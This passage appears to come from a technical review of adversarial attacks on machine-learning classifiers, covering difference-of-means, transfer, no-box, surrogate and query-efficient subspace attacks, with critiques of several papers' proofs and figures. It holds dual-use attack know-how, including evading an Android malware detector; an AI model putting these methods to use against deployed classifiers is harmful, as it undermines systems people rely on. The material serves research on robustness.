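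*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) measures how vulnerable a linear classifier is by the angle between its weights w and m, the weights of the classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. If the data barely vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction hardly affects accuracy but can bring the boundary much closer to the inputs. In the two-feature example the angle is 63 degrees, and the tilt raises accuracy from 80% for the nearest-mean classifier to 91% for the best classifier.

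### Classifiers built to resist attack

An attacker who adds the same vector to every input of a class moves the mean of that class. No classifier can therefore do better against this attacker than the best classifier for the two shifted classes. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) use this argument to find the most robust classifier for Gaussian classes, which is the best ordinary classifier for the classes after the most damaging shift.

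In the two-feature example with an L∞ budget of 0.368, the most damaging shift moves class A by (0.368, −0.069) and class B by the same amount in the opposite direction. The best classifier for the shifted classes ignores x₂ and checks only whether x₁ is above 1. It correctly labels 84% of unattacked inputs, down from 91%, and 74% of attacked inputs, up from 50%. Against this classifier, the attack that uses the sign of the difference of means works as well as any other L∞ attack.

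*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proves a similar result for its own Gaussian model. For the least favourable class means, the gradient of a robust classifier can lie closer to the line joining the means than the gradient of an ordinary classifier does. So the difference of means may be a better attack direction against a robust model, although the attacker will usually have to move the input further.

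### What the covariance costs

With d features, a class mean has d entries, while Σ has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries because it is symmetric.

| Input | Dimension | Entries in one class mean | Distinct entries in Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 784 | 307,720 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 3,072 | 4,720,128 |
| 299 × 299 colour photograph | 268,203 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

At four bytes per number, the last matrix would take up about 144 gigabytes.

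The attacker also needs more samples, because an estimate of Σ from fewer images than features has no inverse. The estimate also has no inverse if a pixel is black in every image, since that pixel has zero variance.

The estimated weights can be poor even with enough images to invert Σ. For normally distributed data with accurately known means, a standard approximation for the cosine between the estimated and true weights is √(1 − d/n), where n is the number of images. The cosine is measured after rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions. The approximation gives 0.97 for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 0.62 for 5,000.

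The inverse divides by the variance in each principal direction, so the directions with the least variance get the most weight. In photographs these are mostly fine, pixel-level patterns, and a small error in their variance causes a large error in w. A common remedy is to add a constant τ to every variance and use

(Σ + τI)⁻¹m

Setting τ = 0 gives the full correction, and as τ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. In the two-feature example, the signs stay correct for any τ below 0.8, even though each feature's variance is only 1.

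Σ⁻¹m is also the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method. The corrected attack is therefore equivalent to a transfer attack from a linear surrogate that the attacker computes with a formula instead of training step by step.

The derivation assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If they don't, the best boundary is curved, and in extreme cases the difference of means, m, is useless. Suppose both classes have their mean at (0, 0), but the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other. Then m is zero, but a classifier can still separate most inputs by checking whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

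*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) edits images from one class so that their mean and covariance match those of another. It uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. When the two classes have equal covariances, the edit simply adds the difference between their means to each image. The edits test which statistics a network relies on. If it relies only on means and covariances, it should classify the edited images as the other class. The method is not designed to keep the change to each image within a small limit.

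### From linear classifiers to networks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, ask when the difference of means also fools a classifier that isn't linear in its input. They write the classifier as

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where φ turns the input into a list of features and the last step is linear. In a neural network, φ is everything except the last layer. The classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted label.

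Let D be half the difference between the mean features of the two classes. The argument has two conditions. First, w must point broadly in the direction of D. Tramèr and colleagues call the cosine between them Δ, and require it to be positive and much larger than the classifier's error rate. Second, φ must roughly preserve the attack's direction. The attacker shifts x by r, a step of length ε along the difference of means in the input, towards the other class. The features then change by

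φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αD + βD⊥

where D⊥ is at right angles to D and equally long. The α part moves the features along the line between the class means, and the β part moves them sideways. When −yα = 1, the features have moved half the distance between the means, which is about enough to take an average input to the boundary. The sideways part may push the score back, so the theorem requires an extra margin:

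E(−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E|β|

If both conditions hold, the shifted inputs fool the classifier "with non-zero probability". This is a weak guarantee, since a success rate of one in a million would satisfy it.

The printed margin is also too small. The proof uses 1 − Δ as the upper bound on the cosine between w and D⊥, but by the Pythagorean theorem the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.5, the factor in front of E|β| should be 1.73 instead of 1. The correction makes no difference for linear models, because φ leaves their input unchanged and β is zero.

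Tramèr and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST 3s and 7s, shifting each image by an L2 distance of 4. Some images showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit, but a person could read them easily. The shift cut accuracy from at least 98% to between 39% and 51% for a linear model, a quadratic model and a fully connected network. A convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, still labelled 76% correctly. It had the highest Δ of the four models, at 0.79, but was the only one whose φ failed the printed second condition. A network's last layer can be well aligned with the class means while its earlier layers change the direction of the attack.

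They also found that any linear or quadratic model whose weights were not aligned with the class means had low accuracy on this task. If so, every accurate linear or quadratic model is vulnerable to the same shift. This may not hold for other tasks, because it depends on the data. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the difference-of-means attack was less effective than random noise on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the networks' boundaries are less aligned with the class means there than on MNIST. They inferred this from the success rates and don't report the angles.

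Tramèr and colleagues then built a task on which transfer fails. They allowed negative pixel values and altered two pixels near the centre of each digit. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model can't and has to rely on the shape of the digit.

Before this change, adversarial examples that followed one model's gradient fooled the other more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the attack on each had no effect on the other. According to the paper, flipping the sign of the two centre pixels fools the quadratic model. Flipping both would leave their product unchanged, so the attack presumably flips only one.

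This experiment used gradients rather than the difference of means. If positive and negative values are equally common at each of the two pixels in both classes, each pixel has the same mean in both classes. An attack that uses the difference of means then changes neither pixel, so it does not affect the output of a quadratic model that relies only on their product.

### Directions that accurate classifiers share

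For linear classifiers, there is a short proof that the difference of means always helps. Take any linear classifier that labels a set of samples correctly. Its score is positive for every sample of one class and negative for every sample of the other, so the same is true of the average scores:

w·μ₊ + b > 0 and w·μ₋ + b < 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives w·(μ₊ − μ₋) > 0. Moving an input along the difference of means therefore changes the score of any accurate linear classifier in the desired direction.

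*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves this for a different direction, the weights of the *max-margin classifier*. This is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest samples. Its weights are a weighted sum of samples in which the two classes have equal and opposite total weight. The difference of means has the same form, so the proof covers it too.

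Charles and colleagues call a direction adversarial if some step along it, however long, changes the label, so an adversarial direction may not work for an attack with a small budget. They claim that a single step length works for every accurate linear classifier and every sample, but their corollary guarantees this for only one sample per classifier. Other samples may need an arbitrarily long step if the boundary runs nearly parallel to the attack direction.

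A second theorem drops the requirement that the classifiers make no mistakes. It concerns two linear classifiers, each trained on its own n samples from the same distribution. With high probability they share an adversarial direction that works on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

samples from each training set. Here ρ is the share of samples that a classifier fails to label both correctly and confidently, B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and R is the largest length of an input. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.02 and BR = 10, the theorem covers 6,386 samples in each set. With BR = 42 it covers none.

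Charles and colleagues extend the idea to some small neural networks. The networks have one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the output layer has no negative weights. The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex region. Take one sample inside the region and one outside it. The outside sample is beyond at least one of the region's flat faces, so moving in the direction from the inside sample to the outside one brings any input in the region closer to that face, and eventually across it. (The printed proof says that the outside sample is beyond every face. This is false, but one face is enough.)

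Here the difference between two individual samples comes with a guarantee and the difference of means does not. If the outside samples surround the region, their average may lie inside it. A small example with three samples shows the failure. The points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) belong to class +1, and (0, −1) belongs to class −1. The difference of means is (0, 2), which is also the max-margin direction. A network with two ReLU units can compute |x₁| and return +1 whenever it exceeds ½, which labels all three points correctly. Moving (0, −1) along (0, 2) never changes x₁, so the label stays −1 forever. (Charles and colleagues print another network for these three points, but with their numbers it gives all three the same label.)

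Their experiments also suggest that linear directions may not work well for attacking neural networks. They trained 50 linear classifiers and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 MNIST images. Adversarial examples made for one linear classifier often fooled the others, but they fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, drop the restriction on the type of classifier and make an assumption about the data instead. They suppose that a smooth function g generates every image from a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers. *Smooth* means here that a small change to the numbers can cause only a small change to the image. Now take two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of images, and suppose that neither gives any one label to more than a share ½ − δ of them. If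 g magnifies distances by at most a factor L, the share of images for which a single change of length η or less alters both classifiers' labels is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²) − 2δ

For η = 2L and δ = 0.02, this is 79%. Whether such a change is small depends on the generator. If the generator takes 100 random numbers, L = 1 and images are scaled to a typical length of about 10, the change would be a fifth of the image's length.

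The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the change, which may differ for each image and each pair of classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues call the shared change "classifier-agnostic", but they prove only that each pair of classifiers has one. Charles and colleagues identify a single direction that works against many classifiers, though only for simple ones and with no limit on the step size.

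### Word frequencies

For a text classifier, the attacker can count words instead of averaging pixels. The counts lead directly to *naive Bayes*, a simple classifier that treats the words of a text as independent once the class is known. For film reviews, its score is

log (P(positive) / P(negative)) + Σ n(v) · log (p₊(v) / p₋(v))

where the sum runs over all words v, n(v) is the number of times v occurs in the review, and p₊(v) and p₋(v) are its frequencies in positive and negative reviews. The weight of a word is the logarithm of the ratio of its two frequencies. An attacker who has labelled reviews can compute these weights by counting, and can use them as a guess at what another classifier has learned.

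Suppose "dull" occurs 40 times per 100,000 words in negative reviews and 5 times in positive ones, while "slow" occurs 30 and 20 times. The weights are −2.08 and −0.41, so replacing "dull" with "slow" raises the score by 1.67. The attacker can rank all possible replacements by how much they raise the score and make the best ones first, until the share of changed words reaches the budget.

The ratio works better than the difference in frequency because common words dominate the difference. If "the" occurs 5,000 times per 100,000 words in one class and 5,100 in the other, the difference of 100 is larger than the difference for "dull", but the weight is only 0.02. Using the ratio makes the same correction as dividing by the variance in the Gaussian case, because the variance of a rare word's count is about equal to its mean. When two frequencies are close, their difference divided by their average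 is nearly the logarithm of their ratio. For "slow", the division gives −0.40 and the logarithm gives −0.41.

Naive Bayes ignores how words affect each other, so "good" has a positive weight even after "not". A word that occurs once in positive reviews and never in negative ones has an infinite ratio, which attackers can avoid by adding a small constant to every count. Word counts also don't show which replacements preserve the meaning, so the attacker also needs a list of synonyms or some other test of meaning. Replacing "dull" with "superb" would raise the score much more than a synonym would, but the review would then really be more positive.

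The same approach works for other yes-or-no features. Tramèr and colleagues applied the difference of means to Android malware detection and rounded the result so that each feature stayed either present or absent. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Patterns drawn without data

All the attacks so far require samples of the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, use no samples, and rely on general knowledge of how image networks work. The first layers of these networks respond mainly to edges and textures, which are the *high-frequency* part of an image. Smooth areas and gradual shading are the *low-frequency* part. Their attack removes some of the photograph's own fine detail and adds misleading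 detail in its place:

1. The attacker draws a pattern of twelve concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrinks it and repeats it in a 6 × 6 grid over the whole image.
2. The attacker blurs the photograph, which leaves its low frequencies, and subtracts a blurred copy of the pattern from the pattern itself, which leaves its high frequencies.
3. The attacker adds the two results and clips every pixel to within ε of the original photograph.

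If x is the photograph, p the pattern and G the blur, the attack is

clip(G(x) + λ · (p − G(p)))

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. The attack is untargeted, because the circles don't represent any particular class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ten networks had all labelled correctly. With an L∞ budget of 25.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, the average success rate was 98.13%. The best earlier attack that they count as "no-box" trains a small surrogate on a few collected images. It averaged 68.74% on eight of the networks, where the circles averaged 97.8%.

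A budget of 25.5 is a tenth of the full colour range, which is large for this literature. At a budget of 16, the average success rate was 88.67%, ranging from 70.3% to 98.3% across the networks. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison, which used a ResNet-152 as its surrogate, averaged 88.84% on the other nine networks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which properties of the pattern affect the attack's success. Noise that shifted whole rows of pixels together worked better than noise that shifted each pixel separately, much as stripes and squares work better than scattered pixels in random search. Success rates rose with the number of repetitions up to about a 4 × 4 grid, and with the number of circles up to about eight. Circles usually did better than squares or diamonds. They also changed the networks' intermediate features the most, which makes a wrong label more likely, but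 Zhang and colleagues do not explain why circles have this effect.

These tests weaken the claim that the attack needs no access to models. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of circles and the size of the tiles from results on the same ten networks used in the main comparison. An attacker who copies the published settings sends no queries, but the researchers sent a great many queries to find those settings. They tested the attack more fairly on other tasks, keeping the number of tiles and the other settings the same. On nine classifiers that distinguish bird species, car models or aircraft types, the attack led to the wrong label on 38.85% of images with a budget of 10.

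The attack was less successful against defended networks, averaging 36.91% across six of them with a budget of 16, and Zhang and colleagues used larger tiles for these networks. The rate varied widely by type of defence. Three networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models mislabelled between 48% and 62% of the attacked images. The other three, which had built-in noise removal, mislabelled between 14% and 21%, but they also mislabelled between 9% and 15% of the unaltered images, so the attack added only about five or six percentage points.

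### Few recent successors

Few attacks published in 2025 and 2026 use only data statistics. Research on frequencies continues, but mostly for attacks that need a model's gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) alters an image's frequencies while following a surrogate model's gradient. *Frame the adversary* (2026) replaces hand-picked frequency ranges with a more general mathematical method, but builds on projected gradient descent.

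Attacks now often use large pretrained models where they might have used class averages. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to attack a classifier using the names of its classes. The attacker needs a public image dataset but no samples from the target's data.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, criticize transfer attacks, much as Qin and colleagues do, for often relying on the target's training data and on knowing how many classes it distinguishes. Published tests of the difference of means have the same weakness, because researchers usually compute the means from the target's training data. An attacker who collects other images of the same classes would get somewhat different means, and the signs of their difference would change first at the pixels where the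 classes differ least.

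## Data used to train a local model or shorten the search

Class averages and word counts use only a small part of the information in a set of images. An attacker with the same images can also train a network on them and attack that network, or use them to choose which directions to try when querying the target.

### Twenty images and an auto-encoder

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) gave the attacker no queries, no pretrained model and at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image under attack. A classifier trained on so few images mostly memorises them, and adversarial examples made against it lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks only from 87.55% to 81.29%.

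They therefore trained an *auto-encoder*. This is a network with two parts: an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. A plain auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input, which it can do without telling the classes apart. Li and colleagues changed the task. They picked one image from each class as a prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trained the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class. If yᵢ is the class of image xᵢ, the network minimises

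(1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x^(yᵢ)‖²

The network must distinguish the two classes to do this well. To attack an image of class 0, the attacker changes it within the budget so that the output moves away from x⁽⁰⁾ and towards x⁽¹⁾. A second stage pushes the encoder's code further in the same direction, which usually helps the example transfer.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight networks on 5,000 images, at an L∞ budget of 0.1.

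| Surrogate | Average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 20 images | 81.29% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder with prototypes, one decoder | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder with prototypes, 20 decoders | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images | 36.26% |

Auto-encoders trained on twenty images seem to beat a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million here, but the order reverses at a budget of 0.08, with 43.11% for the best auto-encoder and 39.24% for the ResNet-50. The comparison also appears to favour the auto-encoders, because the attack on the ResNet-50 used 300 steps of an ordinary gradient method without the second stage.

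A surrogate for this purpose needn't be a good classifier. The auto-encoders with prototypes correctly classified only 73.12% of new images from their two classes, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker can also skip the first stage and push an image's code towards the code of a real image from the other class. Average accuracy was then 32.47%, only slightly worse for the attacker than the 31.26% with that stage included. This resembles the difference of means, but uses a network's code instead of pixels.

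### Attacking only the first layer

When a network is trained on little data, its errors arise mainly in the later layers, because a few images are enough for the first layers to learn edges and textures. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and attacked only its first layer.

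Let φ(x) be the output of that layer. The attacker picks a guide image x_g from another class and searches within the budget for an image x′ that minimises the distance between φ(x′) and φ(x_g). The first layer then produces similar outputs for x′ and x_g, although x′ still looks like the original image to a person.

The surrogate's first layer differs from the target's, so Sun and colleagues added a correction. If the surrogate's first-layer weights are W and the target's are W + WA for some matrix A, then

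(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as a change to the input. The attacker doesn't know A, but can look for an image that still matches the guide after the worst small disturbance to both:

min over x′ of max over Δ, Δ_g of distance(φ(x′ + Δ), φ(x_g + Δ_g))

Networks with different architectures may have no such matrix A, so the identity motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

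At a budget of 0.1, attacking the whole ResNet-18 lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks from 66.99% to 50.31%. Attacking only the first layer lowered it to 26.69%, and adding the correction lowered it to 17.37%. With the same basic gradient method, a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet lowered it to 14.25%. The paper bases its claim that the attack comes within about 3 percentage points of one with complete data on this comparison. With the best variant of the gradient method, the full surrogate lowered accuracy to 9.74%, nearly 8 points below the corrected attack.

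Sun and colleagues also report that the first-layer attack beats the auto-encoders, reducing the targets' accuracy to 17.37% compared with 29.29%. But their auto-encoder figures almost exactly match those of Li and colleagues, who used different images. Before the attack, the same seven architectures labelled about 87% of Li and colleagues' images correctly, compared with 67% of Sun and colleagues' images. The auto-encoders thus left the targets with about 34% of their original accuracy, and the first-layer attack left them with about 26%. Without the correction, the first-layer attack left them with about 40%, so its lead probably comes from the correction.

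The attacker needs even less than 1,000 labelled images. Sun and colleagues trained a surrogate on the same images without labels and reached 18.08%. With a ResNet-50 trained on another dataset, STL-10, they reached 15.96%. They call STL-10 "out-of-distribution", but its images come from ImageNet, so the test is weak evidence for how an attacker would do with images that really are different.

Against networks trained to resist attack, the small surrogate worked better than the full one. One such ResNet-50 classified 55.62% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.11% under the attack from the full surrogate and to 29.13% under the first-layer attack. Sun and colleagues do not explain why the small surrogate worked better.

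### Borrowing a whole network

Most transfer attacks use a surrogate trained on plenty of data. This works well for untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, judging by the figures of 36.26% and 9.74%. Targeted transfer is much harder. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 0.05, aiming for the label to which the target model gave the lowest probability. Examples made with the best single surrogate transferred for 0.2% of images. Attacking three surrogates at once raised this to 3.4%.

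On the smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeted examples made with a combination of surrogates transferred for about 63% of images. With a single surrogate, the rate was at most 35% on MNIST and 53% on CIFAR-10. Combining surrogates probably helps because an example that fools several networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

An attacker who has a network but no images can still make a *universal perturbation*, a single change to add to every image. One way is to start from random noise and adjust it, within the budget, until the network's layers respond to it as strongly as possible. The attacker hopes these responses will overwhelm those caused by the image. Only the making of the perturbation is "data-free", because the network learned its weights from a large training set. Unlike the difference of means, this kind of perturbation doesn't point towards any particular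 class.

### Principal components

A query attacker can use data without training anything. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis finds those directions. Bhagoji and colleagues used it to choose where to measure slopes:

1. The attacker collects images similar to the target's, subtracts their mean, and computes the k directions u₁, …, u_k in which they vary most. These have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
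2. The attacker measures the slope βᵢ along each direction with a symmetric difference, which takes two queries.
3. The attacker adds up the results, ĝ = β₁u₁ + … + β_k u_k.
4. The attacker moves the image along ĝ, or along the signs of its entries, keeps it within the budget, and returns to step 2.

Each estimate takes 2k queries instead of 2d. With k = 100, an estimate for an MNIST digit takes 200 queries instead of 1,568, and a 40-step attack takes 8,000 instead of 62,720. With k = 400, an estimate for a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 800 queries instead of 6,144. The images need no labels, and the attacker computes the components only once.

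The estimate ĝ is the projection of the gradient onto the *subspace* spanned by the k directions. The attacker learns nothing about any part of the gradient at right angles to this subspace, even by repeating the queries.

In the two-feature example, the inputs from both classes together vary most in the direction (0.79, 0.61), which accounts for about 95% of the variance. An attacker who keeps only this component measures a slope of 2.03 along it and estimates the gradient as (1.61, 1.24). The true gradient is (5.79, −4.21), so the estimate has the wrong sign for x₂ and captures only 8% of the gradient's squared length. Moving along this component, the attacker has to go a Euclidean distance of 1.82 to reach the boundary, compared with the minimum of 0.515.

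The principal component fails because the classifier relies on a direction in which the data hardly vary. Principal components describe the images, so an attack that uses them depends on the classifier's gradient lying mostly in their span.

### AutoZOOM: a decoder for noise

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) changed ZOO in two ways. It replaced ZOO's 128 separate pixel estimates per step with one estimate along a random direction, cutting the queries per step from 256 to two. It also searched in a small space and used a decoder to turn each point into a full-sized perturbation.

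One decoder was the second half of an auto-encoder trained on unlabelled images, none of them from the target's training set or among the images under attack. The other enlarged a small noise image by interpolating between its pixels, which requires no data. On ImageNet, the small space had about 1.15% as many dimensions as the original.

The table gives the mean number of queries before the first success in targeted attacks on 50 images per dataset. ZOO also enlarged a small noise image, so all four attacks searched spaces of the same size.

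| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, resizing | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, auto-encoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 612 | 624 | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, auto-encoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 |

AutoZOOM achieves most of its query savings over ZOO without using training data. On ImageNet, it needed about 1/156 of ZOO's queries with plain resizing, and a trained auto-encoder saved only another 5%. The auto-encoder saved 17% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

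Even the CIFAR-10 figure is partly an effect of where the counting stops. The auto-encoder's first successes were about 27% further from the original images than those found with resizing. When Tu and colleagues counted queries until the change was below a fixed size, the auto-encoder needed 991 and resizing 835. (With a different starting weight on the attack term in the loss, the auto-encoder won clearly, 346 to 1,006.)

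Searching a small space matters on large images. Without it, the ImageNet attack didn't succeed within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, searching the small space reduced the number of queries by roughly 35 to 40%.

### How good a subspace has to be

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, applied the same idea to HopSkipJump by drawing its probes from a subspace. QEBA has three versions:

- In the *spatial* version, the attacker draws noise on a coarse grid and enlarges it. This needs no data.
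- In the *frequency* version, the attacker draws only low-frequency waves, which needs no data either.
- In the *intrinsic* version, the attacker computes gradients for many images on a reference model and keeps their principal components.

The intrinsic version takes the principal components of gradients, whereas the method of Bhagoji and colleagues takes those of images. It therefore finds the directions to which a network is sensitive, but the attacker needs a trained network whose weights are readable. That network need not have been trained on the target's training data.

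Li and colleagues work out when a subspace helps. Let m be the full number of dimensions, n the number in the subspace, B the number of probes, and ρ the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace as a fraction of its full length. For very small probes at right angles to each other, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

c · ρ · √(B/n)

where c lies between 2/π and 1. Without a subspace, ρ = 1 and n = m, which gives c√(B/m). The subspace therefore multiplies the cosine by about ρ√(m/n), and it helps only if

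ρ² > n/m

The subspace helps only if it contains more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace contains exactly that share on average, so it gives no advantage.

For a 224 × 224 colour image and 100 probes, the cosine without a subspace is about 0.02. Li and colleagues found that a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions could contain half of the gradient's length, and say this raises the cosine to about 0.06. But their formula only doubles the cosine (½ × √16 = 2), to about 0.04, or 0.052 with the largest possible c. Doubling the cosine is still a large gain, because an attacker without the subspace would need four times as many probes to match it.

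Probing only within the subspace limits the expected cosine. With ρ = 0.5, it cannot exceed 0.5, however many probes the attacker uses. On a large image, this limit would matter only if the attacker used tens of thousands of directions per estimate.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, QEBA also produced adversarial images much closer to the originals than HopSkipJump did with the same number of queries.

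### Directions learned from unrelated images

An attacker may have no images that resemble the target's data. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how different auxiliary images can be from that data and still be useful.

In one attack, the attacker computes gradients on a reference model, usually for 9,000 images, and marks the most important parts of each gradient using a method that explains the model's decisions. The attacker then trains an auto-encoder to compress these gradients. An existing query attack is then run with decoded random codes in place of random noise.

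The paper also offers a proof that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank". It shows that, for a linear approximation of a network with C classes, the smallest L2 perturbation is a combination of the gradients of the class outputs, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. But this space can differ from image to image, and an attacker can't compute it without the weights. The proof therefore doesn't explain why one subspace should work for all images, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

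The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on 100 images per network, with and without the learned directions. The first three networks were trained on ImageNet at some point, and the auxiliary images also came from ImageNet.

| Target | HopSkipJump | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
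| ResNet-50, bird species, pretrained on ImageNet | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, bird species, trained from scratch | 1.81 | 0.58 |

The largest reported saving in queries was on the pretrained bird classifier. Plain HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries per image to bring 34% of the images within an L2 distance of 2, and the new version needed fewer than 1,000. The gains on the ImageNet classifiers were much smaller, and on a classifier of car models the median distance fell only from 2.94 to 2.51.

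Liu and colleagues varied the auxiliary images for the bird classifier trained from scratch. The median distance was 0.58 with ImageNet, 0.64 with Caltech-101 (another general collection), 0.75 with photographs of faces and 0.79 with photographs of cars. All four were much better for the attacker than the 1.81 of plain HopSkipJump. With ImageNet images, including more birds helped, but the attack beat plain HopSkipJump even with no birds. A smaller set of 1,000 images gave 0.72.

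The auto-encoder can learn little from faces about what distinguishes one bird species from another. What it learns must be more general, perhaps mainly that useful perturbations are smooth and that neighbouring pixels change together. An attacker can get these properties from resizing, without any images or reference model, and on ImageNet AutoZOOM's resizing came within 5% of its auto-encoder. Liu and colleagues' ablation does not include resizing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the data.

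They compare their auto-encoder with principal components of the same gradients, which performed about as badly as unrestricted search. This seems inconsistent with the results of QEBA's intrinsic version. One reason may be that they kept 9,024 components. If each of the 9,000 images supplied one gradient, there can be at most 9,000 meaningful components, so they would have kept all of them instead of selecting the most important ones.

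The attacker can use weak data but still needs a trained reference model. With auxiliary images from Caltech-101, three different reference models gave median distances between 1.24 and 1.43 against the vision transformer. The choice of reference model therefore matters somewhat, though all three did better than plain HopSkipJump.

### Surrogate gradients as a hint

An attacker with a surrogate for the same task can use its gradient for the very image under attack. Cheng, Dong and colleagues, in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, lean their random probes towards it. Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. Each probe is

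u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. With λ = 0 the attacker ignores the surrogate, and with λ = 1 every probe is v itself. The attacker then estimates the gradient from the target's scores, as in other random-direction attacks.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient. The attacker can estimate α with a few queries. One query gives the slope along v, which equals α times the length of the true gradient. The attacker estimates that length from the slopes along S random directions, because the average of their squares is the squared length divided by d. The length changes slowly during an attack, so the attacker re-estimates it only occasionally.

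Cheng and colleagues derive the best λ exactly. With q probes per estimate, the attacker should ignore the surrogate if

α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)

and should use v alone, without any probes, if

α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)

Between these limits, λ rises with α. For Inception-v3 and 50 probes, the upper limit is α = 0.019. A surrogate gradient 89 degrees from the target's is more useful than 50 random directions, which give a cosine of only about 0.014.

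This bears on a disagreement about whether surrogate gradients help at all. Suya and colleagues compared local and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, found them almost at right angles, and decided not to use the local ones. But how much a gradient at a given angle helps depends on the dimension of the image. By the q/d rule, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 is as useful as about 8 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image and about 670 on a 299 × 299 photograph. Surrogate gradients could therefore be nearly useless on small images but valuable on large ones.

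Cheng and colleagues report far fewer queries and higher success rates than earlier attacks. Their rule is the best for probes of this form, though an attacker can do better by measuring v separately. Take a CIFAR-10 image, 50 probes and α = 0.1. Random probes alone give a cosine of about 0.13, and leaning them towards v with the best λ gives about 0.14. If the attacker instead spends one probe on v and 49 on directions at right angles to it and to each other, the squared cosine is

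0.01 + 0.99 × 49/3,071 = 0.026

which gives a cosine of 0.16.

Surrogate gradients also help when the target returns only labels. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Inception-v4, surrogates gave ARS-OPT a large advantage after 2,000 queries but only a small one after 10,000, probably because the attacker had by then learned much of the same information from the target.

### Surrogate examples as starting points

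Suya and colleagues use a surrogate in a simpler way. The attacker first makes an adversarial example against several local models and sends it to the target. If it works, the attack needed only one query. If it fails, the attacker starts a score-based attack from the failed example instead of the original image, but still keeps the total change from the original within the budget.

The table gives the mean number of queries per adversarial example found, for targeted attacks on ordinary networks.

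| Dataset | Share that transfers at once | Query attack | Start from the original | Start from the local example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
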